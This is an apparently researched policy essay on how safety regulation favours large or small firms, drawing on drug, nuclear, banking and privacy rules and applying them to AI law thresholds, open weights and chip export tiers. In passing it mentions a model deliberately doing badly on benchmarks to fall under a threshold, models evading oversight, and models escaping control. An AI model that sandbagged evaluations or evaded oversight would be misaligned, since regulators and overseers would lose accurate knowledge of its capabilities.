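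#### Large and small drug companies

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon looked at which companies were still innovating, measuring innovation by the sales of new drugs in their first three years on the market.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies launching at least one new drug | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
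| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The largest companies could sell a drug abroad while they waited for the FDA, whereas a small domestic firm had to find a foreign licensee. Of 28 American discoveries that reached Britain between 1972 and 1974, 18 either reached the United States later or had not arrived there. The number of innovating companies fell partly because there were only a third as many new drugs, and fewer drugs usually come from fewer firms. With only 76 new drugs in five years, one or two big sellers could also have changed the top four's share substantially.

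Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, applied the British comparison to American firms of different sizes, measured by research spending. The smaller firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost only a little productivity and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than enough to compensate. This result is the best evidence from any of these industries that a safety rule can enrich the leading firms, and the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts it when a rule is much harder on small firms.

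But tighter rules do not always concentrate an industry. In *Technology, Regulation, and Market Structure in the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry*, Temin (1979) found that new technology and regulation in the 1950s made drug companies much larger without making the industry more concentrated.

Large companies also got their drugs through the FDA faster. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, including some that the FDA had not approved, and found that two causes accounted for as much as 70% of the advantage. The FDA was quicker with companies it already knew, and it hurried the first drugs for a disease, when patients' groups were pressing hardest. Political influence had no consistent effect, although many economists had taken the advantage as a sign that large companies had captured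 the agency. A regulator that has not been captured may therefore still be slower with companies it doesn't know.

That disadvantage can be reduced. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which Mary Olson found that large firms' advantage had disappeared by then and argued that changes to an agency's incentives can weaken it. A 1992 law had set target dates for the FDA's reviews and let the agency charge companies for them. The fee for an application with clinical data was more than $4 million in 2025, but the FDA waives it for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees.

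#### How small firms returned

Small drug companies came back in large numbers after genetic engineering opened new ways of finding drugs in the late 1970s. The methods came from universities, so established companies had little head start. According to *Economics of Pharmaceutical Industry*, regulation favoured large firms until biotechnology shifted drug discovery towards small ones. Leadership was also hard to keep. *Market Structure and Drug Innovation* (2004) reports that companies with strong positions in statins or in one type of antidepressant failed to lead the classes of drugs that followed, and that a company's position usually ended with the patent that created it.

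The newcomers often sold or licensed their drugs before the last and most expensive trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up's drug has an even chance of passing a final trial that costs $150 million, and will be worth $500 million if it passes. The trial has an expected gain of $100 million, but the start-up has only $40 million, and one failure would bankrupt it. A large company that runs twenty such trials can expect about ten successes. It also has a sales force and experience with the FDA. If it buys the drug for $80 million, both sides gain.

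Biotechnology therefore brought many new firms into research, but large companies continued to dominate the industry. *Consolidation and Competition* (Kettler, 2001) describes how research-stage companies multiplied while large ones merged. The eight largest sellers' share of American pharmaceutical sales rose from 36% in 1987 to 54.2% in 2007. Mergers explain much of that rise. The approval rules did not require mergers, but the cost of late-stage trials gave small firms a reason to sell to a large company instead of becoming one.

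### Nuclear power

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which charges applicants by the hour to review their plans. NuScale, a start-up, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor. The commission's staff finished their safety review in 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on the 12,000-page application. Any careful designer would have had to do much of that engineering anyway, so the total overstates the cost of regulation.

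By 2023 the 50-megawatt reactor that the commission had certified was out of date, because NuScale was already selling a 77-megawatt version, which needed further approval. Six years of licensing had delayed NuScale, but it also had trouble finding customers. Its first, a group of utilities in the western United States, cancelled its project that November. The estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, which the developers blamed on materials and interest rates, and too few utilities had agreed to buy the electricity.

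The causes of the collapse in reactor orders in the 1970s are similarly uncertain. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors a year at the start of the decade, and later cancelled every one they ordered after 1974. Orders collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the stricter rules that followed it, but regulation had already tightened after a 1971 court ruling forced the government to carry out fuller environmental reviews. Growth in electricity demand also fell, from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to less than half that afterwards, leaving utilities with orders for power stations they would not need.

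Interest rates made every delay more expensive. The table shows what a plant costs by the time it opens if the builder spends $1 billion in equal yearly amounts and pays interest on the money until then.

| Interest rate | Six years to build | Twelve years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1.16 billion | $1.41 billion |
| 12% | $1.35 billion | $2.01 billion |

Six more years add $250 million at the lower rate and $660 million at the higher one. Blaming the regulator for the whole $660 million and the central bank for everything above the 6% figure counts some of the money twice. Delays had other causes too. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the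 later increase in the cost of containment buildings. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but its construction costs fell as it built more.

Four main companies supplied American reactors in the early 1970s. Combustion Engineering's reactor business eventually passed to Westinghouse, the French company Framatome took over much of Babcock & Wilcox's, and General Electric combined its own with Hitachi's. The survivors had fewer rivals but did not prosper. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after heavy losses on four reactors in Georgia and South Carolina, although it had an approved design and its customers had licences. Utilities could buy coal and gas plants instead, so the remaining vendors could not raise their prices much.

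Congress tried to help new designs with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. In October 2025 the commission cut its hourly charge for advanced reactor applicants from $318 to $148. The cut would save an applicant $34 million on a 200,000-hour review, about 7% of what NuScale said it had spent. The discount depends on the type of reactor, so it helps Westinghouse as well as start-ups.

Reviews did get faster. The commission approved NuScale's larger design in May 2025, after less than two years. In December it completed its safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, which took about 18 months instead of the planned 27. The lower fee can't be the reason, because one review ended before the fee took effect and the other ended two months after. A likelier cause is political pressure for deadlines, including an executive order in May 2025 that set an 18-month limit. Demand had also returned, partly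 because of AI. Google and Amazon signed agreements with developers of small reactors in October 2024.

### Banking

Americans founded an average of more than 130 banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. In 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, lengthened the period of special supervision for new banks from three years to seven. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which broadly tightened financial rules. But the economy was also weak and interest rates were close to zero, which hurts new banks in particular because they have no older loans still earning higher rates.

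Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where Are All the New Banks*, used data on about 3,100 counties from 1976 onwards to estimate how the number of new banks depended on interest rates, population, income and similar conditions, with a separate term for each new set of rules. Their main model predicted 136 new banks for 2006, before the financial crisis. With the economic conditions of 2013 and no change in the rules, it predicted 34, which is 75% fewer. With the economic conditions of 2006 and whatever else had changed from 2010 onwards, it predicted 9, which is 94% fewer than the 136.

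The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause could discourage the same founder. Together, the two causes leave about two new banks a year, close to what happened. The second percentage covers everything that changed after 2010 and was missing from the model, so it includes more than the effect of regulation, such as fear of another crisis and any special effect of interest rates near zero. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused between none and 93% of the decline.

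Some of their simpler evidence counts against compliance costs as the explanation. Banks' non-interest expenses did not visibly rise relative to their assets. Existing banks, which were not subject to the FDIC's longer supervision of new banks, also expanded into new areas far less often. The median application fee across the states was only $3,000.

Other observers gave regulation more weight. American Banker's *What Dearth of New Banks Means for the Industry's Future*, an opinion piece, took a 2015 Richmond Fed study as evidence that regulatory policy had played a significant part. A banker interviewed by the Richmond Fed said younger colleagues were frustrated with both the rules and the economy, and that many thought starting a bank was no longer worth it.

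Later events tested both explanations. The FDIC returned to three years of special supervision in 2016, and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate above 5% in 2023. Bank formation stayed low after both changes, with only nine new banks in 2023 and an average below seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, attribute most of the recent decline to technology. Online banking lets large banks compete with new ones in distant towns without opening branches there.

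Their model predicts that large cuts in both regulation and required starting capital would add about 13 new banks a year to a predicted 16, although their conclusion puts the gain at five or six. Either gain is small compared with the 185 banks a year that opened between 1960 and 2006. The model also uses crude measures. It represents regulation partly by the number of pages in the Federal Register, which covers the rules for every industry, and technology by total private investment in computing and software. That investment has grown for sixty years, so it may reflect other long-term trends. Low interest rates probably explain much of the sudden stop in bank openings after 2009, but they can't explain why it lasted.

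#### Staying below the line

Size thresholds offer a more direct measure of what rules cost. Under Dodd-Frank, a bank that reached $10 billion in assets faced a cap on its debit-card fees, supervision by a new consumer agency and yearly tests of whether it could survive a recession. Stricter rules began at $50 billion. If banks' sizes varied smoothly, there would be about as many banks just above $10 billion as just below it. A cluster below the line means some banks are holding back their growth, and the growth they give up indicates what they think the rules would cost. If a bank that would earn $1 million a year on each extra $100 million of assets stops $300 million short of its natural size, it must expect the rules to cost at least $3 million a year.

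*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses such clusters to estimate what regulation costs banks. Its estimates are substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own, which is a reason to be wary of what companies say about the cost of rules they oppose. French companies cluster in the same way below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. Economists estimate that these rules reduce innovation and growth across the French economy by 5.7%, partly because a firm near the threshold has less reason to invent something that would make it grow.

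In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve apply some of the stricter rules from $100 billion. It also raised the stress-test threshold from $10 billion to $250 billion but left the threshold for the debit-card cap unchanged. Banks between the old and new thresholds could then grow with less supervision. Silicon Valley Bank did, reaching about $210 billion in assets by the end of 2022, and it failed the following March. The Federal Reserve's own review attributed the failure partly to the weaker standards that followed the 2018 law. Raising a threshold can free medium-sized firms from unnecessary rules, but it can also exempt a firm large enough to cause a crisis.

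### A privacy law with no approval step

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies may use personal data. Although it does not require approval in advance, it made one market more concentrated for a time. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

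Website owners were responsible for how their suppliers used data, so they had good reason to prefer well-known suppliers. But the overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. It lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect on phone apps. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. The results may differ because the studies counted different things, since a supplier can win back the websites it loses, but an app that nobody builds never appears in the market.

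### What carries over to AI

Drug regulation is the closest match for proposals to test AI models before release, and it has the strongest evidence of harm to small firms. How much of that harm AI regulation repeats would depend on the length of the review. FDA reviews took 20 months longer after 1962, whereas Demis Hassabis proposed AI reviews of up to 30 days. However, frontier models earn their best margins in a few months, so a one-month delay would take up a much larger share of a model's commercial life than of a drug's. American drug companies launched more than 50 new drugs in some years of the late 1950s under a rule that let them sell a drug if the FDA had not objected within 60 days. A similar default for AI would prevent reviews from getting longer, but developers could release a model before anyone had finished checking it.

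Companies that a regulator knows well would probably have an advantage in AI too, since OpenAI and Google would submit several models a year and a newcomer might submit one. A new regulator could easily copy the FDA's current target dates and waived first fee.

Small drug companies survived by selling their drugs to other companies, but this route is less promising for AI start-ups. A biotechnology start-up can get a good price for a drug because a patent stops others from copying it. Economists such as Azoulay doubt that patents or secrecy protect AI models nearly as well. The likely buyers would also be the leading developers and cloud companies, so each sale would strengthen an incumbent. The existence of many AI start-ups would then be weak evidence that anyone can still reach the frontier.

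Reactor makers lost business because electricity demand slowed and utilities could buy other kinds of power station. Demand for AI is growing quickly, so leading AI developers could profit from a rival's exit in a way that Westinghouse could not. Open-weight models would limit that profit if the rules allowed them to stay on the market. NuScale's outdated certificate is a more direct warning for AI, because developers replace their models far more often than engineers redesign reactors. If a regulator approved each version separately, small developers would always be waiting for approval.

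Looking for clusters below a threshold requires a large number of firms. There are thousands of American banks, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so two of them stopping short of a threshold could be a coincidence. A control group would also be hard to find. British drug companies sold partly in America, which blurred that comparison. The leading AI developers sell almost everywhere, so a law in California or Brussels can change what they do in countries that have no such law.

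## Thresholds and exemptions in AI safety laws

Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold to determine which developers an AI safety law covers, and some have added a test of company size to spare start-ups. The two tests can be combined in several ways, and much of the 2026 argument about start-ups depends on how they are combined.

### Who the laws in force reach

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and has two levels (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has additional duties, mainly to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety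 legislation* (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, how the company secures unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors, and manages the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

| Law | Compute threshold | Size test | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | All frontier developers: a report on each new frontier model, and incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
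| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

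Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). The act builds on California's framework and adds an annual independent audit of large frontier developers. None of the three states requires permission to train or release a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the state laws and calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

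OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI appear to meet both of California's tests. Microsoft and Amazon far exceed the revenue threshold and meet both tests if they have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Europe's list is longer, since Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It probably includes models from Mistral, a French entrant with a tiny fraction of OpenAI's revenue.

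The fines also treat large and small companies differently. California's maximum of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate, while the European maximum for Anthropic would be about $2 billion. But the European maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it exceeds 3% for any company with turnover below €500 million and reaches 30% for a start-up with €50 million. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so a penalty that large is unlikely.

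### SB 1047 and its cost test

The final version of SB 1047, California's first attempt at such a law, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Open-weight developers feared being held responsible for what others did with modified copies of their models.

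An early version of SB 1047 had no cost test, and it also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if their developers expected them to match what a model trained with that much compute could do in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that this clause was meant to allow for better algorithms. It would have covered more start-ups over time, because matching a 2024 frontier model gets cheaper every year. A developer could get an exemption by certifying that its model was unable to cause massive harm, but then had to file its reasoning with a new state agency.

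The legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), a legislative committee's review, amendments made in response to opponents raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer. Removing that power protects companies from an official who might widen the law, but it also means that no official can raise an outdated threshold. From 2027 a state department will recommend changes each year, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

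Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it exempted start-ups and smaller companies. The exemption does not help the largest competitors, because a rival large enough to threaten Anthropic would already be above the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report on putting the law into practice, treats which companies to cover as one of the first choices California must make. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

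### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Because of that second criterion, the compute threshold hardly affects start-ups. A company with $60 million in revenue and a $150 million research budget could train a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations under the law. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt only companies that are already large and whose largest model used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

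In October Politico published a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described it as a translation of the framework into legislative language, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a law with two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 FLOP, whatever the company's size. The draft still contains a $500 million revenue test, but the test no longer determines who the law covers. It therefore seems to separate large frontier developers from small ones, as in California.

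David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, wrote on 17 October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). In November he added the comparison with leading models, which now use about 10^27 FLOP.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has three tiers. Its definition reaches small companies, but whether it would damage them depends on what the lower tier requires. According to Rijo's summary, the biggest laboratories must publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside evaluations. If the lower tier requires only something like California's reports, the burden on a start-up would be slight. The table applies five sets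 of rules to four hypothetical companies.

| Company | June framework | October draft | California | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $60 million revenue, $150 million a year on research | Exempt | Lower tier | Exempt | Exempt | Full duties |
| Medium-sized company: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $600 million revenue, $250 million a year on research | Full duties | Upper tier | Exempt | Exempt | Full duties |
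| Challenger: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million revenue, $1.5 billion a year on research | Full duties | Lower tier | Lower tier | Middle tier | Full duties |
| Leader: 10^27 FLOP, $50 billion revenue, $30 billion a year on research | Full duties | Upper tier | Upper tier | Top tier | Full duties |

The October draft places a heavier burden on the start-up than the June framework does, as Sacks feared, but a lighter one on the challenger. Only the European rules treat the start-up and the leader alike, at least as written.

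Huxiu, a Chinese business outlet, criticised the draft before its full text was public, assuming that it kept the June test and so covered the same five companies as above (Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026)). It still thought the draft would entrench them, because any company that joined them later would have to build a safety team, a reporting system and a relationship with outside evaluators all at once. That objection applies to every size test, however generous.

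A small company could also cross 10^25 FLOP without a large training run of its own. The draft counts the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification", so a company that adapts a large open-weight model, as Cursor and Thinking Machines did with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, might inherit the original model's total. California's law addresses this by requiring that the company itself used the threshold amount of compute. In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. Without a limit of this kind, Sacks's warning about most of Silicon Valley would be plausible, since thousands of companies can afford to adapt an open model.

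Safety advocates complained instead that the draft demanded too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it would let evaluators certify themselves and would hardly ever let the government block a model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The provision that safety advocates object to most is therefore among the most helpful to start-ups, since cheap audits would make it easier for them to enter the market.

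The draft would override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though Cimino has promised to rewrite that part, which he called "not precise enough". A single national rule saves a small company from following several state ones, which helps entrants if the national threshold is well chosen. Hashim complains that the draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards. If the draft also gave no agency the power to change the compute threshold, only Congress could raise it. The June framework avoided this by having an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year.

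### How each test ages

A fixed number of FLOP costs about a quarter as much after five years, and smaller developers also grow. If the leader trains at 10^27 FLOP, a start-up trains at 10^24, and both increase their training compute fourfold each year, the start-up passes a 10^25 threshold after about 20 months and a 10^26 threshold after about 40, while still using a thousandth of the leader's compute.

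Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because they let developers build dangerous models with compute below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with less than 10^25 FLOP after three years. The threshold would then miss dangerous models while still catching harmless ones. Anthropic's framework acknowledges the risk of missing dangerous models and suggests that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capabilities.

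A developer can stay under a compute threshold by distilling a larger model. An earlier version of New York's bill closed this gap by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of at least $5 million. Without that minimum, a hedge fund with $100 million worth of specialised models could have been classified as a frontier developer after spending a few hundred dollars distilling another company's frontier model.

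Legislators can index the threshold to computing prices or to the size of the largest training runs. If it rises as computing prices fall, a run at the threshold always costs about the same, and 10^25 becomes 4 × 10^25 after five years. Even if the largest runs only doubled each year from 10^27, they would by then be 800 times the threshold. Tying the threshold to the largest runs would keep followers exempt however dangerous their models became. In Europe, the Commission may change the threshold, designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it does not. This flexibility also favors companies that can afford staff in Brussels.

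A cost threshold such as SB 1047's exempts larger training runs as compute prices fall. At $80 million for 10^26 FLOP, its $100 million threshold would now exempt runs below about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. In five years, when 10^26 FLOP would cost about $20 million, it would exempt runs below 5 × 10^26. Its weakness is that someone has to decide how to price the chips. Google pays less to use its own chips than a start-up pays to rent them, so a law based on actual spending would favour Google. SB 1047 used market prices for this reason.

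Revenue is easier to check than compute, and inflation erodes a $500 million threshold slowly. At 3% a year, it would be worth about $370 million in today's dollars after ten years. But a revenue test misses laboratories funded by investors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, makes this objection to the bill's June draft, which would have let a rich laboratory with no sales train frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The July version closes the gap by requiring reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a group that California's definition has always covered.

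Revenue thresholds also differ in which revenue they count. California counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, so a small research team inside a supermarket chain could count as a large developer. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, but AI revenue is harder to define. Meta gives models away and earns its money from advertising, some of which AI helps to sell. A company could also reduce its counted AI revenue by bundling a model with other software at no separate price.

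Spending tests cover such companies, and they cover well-funded entrants early. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier begins at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, and its top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending. The 36-month window prevents companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting spending between calendar years. A company that spent $900 million in December and another $900 million in January would stay under a $1 billion limit in both calendar years, but its 36-month total would be $1.8 billion. It could still try to keep spending off its books by having a cloud company pay for the training run in exchange for shares. Because the cost of competing at the frontier keeps rising, a $1 billion test will eventually cover every serious competitor.

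Lawmakers could also define coverage relative to the best model, for example as any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. This threshold would rise automatically as the largest runs grew. But developers would not know in advance whether they were covered, because that would depend on training runs their rivals keep secret. The leading developer could also exempt those behind it by training a larger model, or keep them covered by choosing not to. Tests based on benchmark scores, as in Demis Hassabis's proposal, have the further problem that a developer can train a model to do badly on them.

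Ball's own draft statute includes another option, a threshold of 25 million monthly American users, averaged over a year. The threshold counts users across affiliated companies, so a developer cannot split its customers between subsidiaries to stay below it. An open-weight developer whose models run mainly on other companies' computers might never reach it.

### What happens to a company that grows

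A company that crosses a threshold takes on all the duties at once, which could discourage growth. The effect is probably tiny when a revenue threshold triggers transparency duties. Suppose crossing $500 million in revenue adds $1.5 million a year in compliance costs, the higher published estimate, and the company keeps ten cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It would need $15 million in extra sales, or 3% growth, to cover the cost. For an AI company, expecting to grow by less than 3% would be a more serious problem than the cost of complying with SB 53.

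The timing of these duties may disadvantage companies that reach the thresholds later. California applies its threshold to the previous calendar year, so a company knows by January whether its duties are about to increase. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Anthropic's framework gives covered developers six months from the law's enactment to start working with an independent evaluator. On its plain wording, a company that became covered three years later would have no such period unless a regulator added one.

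A newcomer would also have to find an evaluator. According to the framework, a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist, and a newcomer would compete for the few experts with companies that had employed them for years. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding and the random assignment of evaluators, especially in high-stakes cases, partly to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones. Both measures would also help a newcomer. The October draft lets the laboratory pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the result (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

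Lawmakers could soften the jump in duties at a threshold by giving a company a grace period of, say, a year after it first crosses it, or by phasing the duties in as the company grows. Under the affiliate rules in California's law, a start-up that sells control of itself to Google loses its exemption, which slightly discourages the kind of acquisition that turned small drug companies into suppliers for large ones.

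### Approval and open weights

Under transparency laws, an open-weight developer and a closed one file much the same documents. Requiring approval before release burdens the open-weight developer more, because nobody can recall published weights. The October draft, for example, would let a federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days. OpenAI could comply within hours, but an open-weight developer could never fully comply.

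The tests are harder for open models to pass, too. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act against models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe as deployed, "even taking active safeguards into account". Suppose a closed model and an open model have the same knowledge of biology. The closed model's developer can block dangerous questions and ban suspicious customers, but anyone who downloads the open model can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. An evaluator would correctly report a higher risk for the open model and might recommend refusing it. Under the framework, an agency should also hold models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards, but it could do so and still approve only closed models at the frontier.

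The open developer can lose customers if its models take longer to review. If its model is six months behind the best closed one and spends three months in review while closed models spend one, it reaches customers eight months behind. Users who would have chosen it because it was nearly as good and much cheaper may stay with the closed model.

Regulators could reduce this burden by comparing an open model with those already available for download. If Kimi K3 is on the internet, stopping an American company from publishing an equally capable model prevents little harm and leaves the market to Moonshot. The comparison would help developers that are catching up, but not one that wants to publish a model better than any existing open one, which an open-weight challenger would have to do to join the leaders. A strict approval rule could therefore let many companies compete with older open models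 while keeping open models off the frontier. Whether that is justified depends on how dangerous the newest models are, and the answer can differ between uses such as biology and translation.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The state laws give officials little discretion over individual models. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework but cannot keep the model off the market. The federal government took a different approach in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review. The restriction on Fable 5 did not depend on a compute threshold or revenue test, and it applied to one of the richest developers in the industry.

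While the restriction lasted, it gave foreign customers a reason to try Anthropic's competitors. It followed a dispute with the government, which had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Quartz, 2026). Officials with this much discretion can favour whichever company they like, which might be a newcomer with connections in Washington rather than the largest developer.

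Informal talks ended the restriction after a few weeks, a process that suits large companies better. Anthropic could also keep selling to American customers in the meantime. A start-up with one model and mostly foreign customers would have lost most of its income and might have had nobody to call. An open-weight developer would have been worse off still, because it can't publish weights for Americans alone and so couldn't have released its model at all.

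The October draft seems to respond to that experience. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a frontier model, and it would have to persuade the court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The judge would decide without deferring to the department. These limits would protect a start-up from a hostile official as much as they would protect Anthropic. But the judge would also have to weigh the harm that a suspension would do to the developer and its users. A developer with 200 million users would have a stronger defence on that point than one with 20,000, so a suspension would be easier to get against a small developer.

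Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks for more than the draft provides. He wants testing done by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, whereas the draft lets evaluators certify themselves. He also wants protection against political favouritism. The framework provides this by forbidding an agency to favour or penalise a developer on grounds unrelated to its models' capabilities or test results. A newcomer would need this protection more than Anthropic does, and would also need review deadlines like the FDA's.

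## Export rules that favour large US cloud companies

Officials can also favour companies openly, by deciding in advance who may receive AI chips without asking permission each time. The United States has written two export rules that favour its own cloud companies in this way. The Biden administration issued the first, the AI Diffusion Framework, in January 2025, a week before leaving office, and it was never enforced. The Trump administration's replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Both rules benefit American companies, but the 2025 framework benefited larger ones more.

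### Three tiers of countries

The 2025 framework from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended American controls on AI chips to the whole world. Earlier controls had covered China, other arms-embargoed countries, and parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. The framework required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere but exempted many buyers, depending on where they were headquartered and where they wanted the chips.

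Commentators sorted countries under the rules into three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 close allies, whose companies could buy chips freely for use in those countries. The bottom tier held 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, plus Macau, and exports to them remained effectively banned. The middle tier held everyone else, about 143 countries according to *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025), a blog post by an Oracle executive. Glueck mocked the list for putting Israel in the same tier as Yemen, and noted that Switzerland and Poland had dropped out of the top tier between a leaked draft and the final text.

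Each second-tier country could import chips with a combined rating of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The rating, called total processing performance, is a chip's advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's rating is about 15,831 (1,979 × 8), so the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government could double its country's cap by aligning its export controls and security rules with those of the United States.

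Each buyer could import chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year, equivalent to 1,699 H100s, without a licence. These orders did not count towards the cap. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were in this category, especially those from universities and hospitals.

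BIS capped computing performance rather than the number of chips, so the caps would allow fewer chips with each new, more powerful generation. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated that a country's whole three-year allowance would cover only 13,166 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about as many as one cloud company might put in a single cluster.

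### Two kinds of approved company

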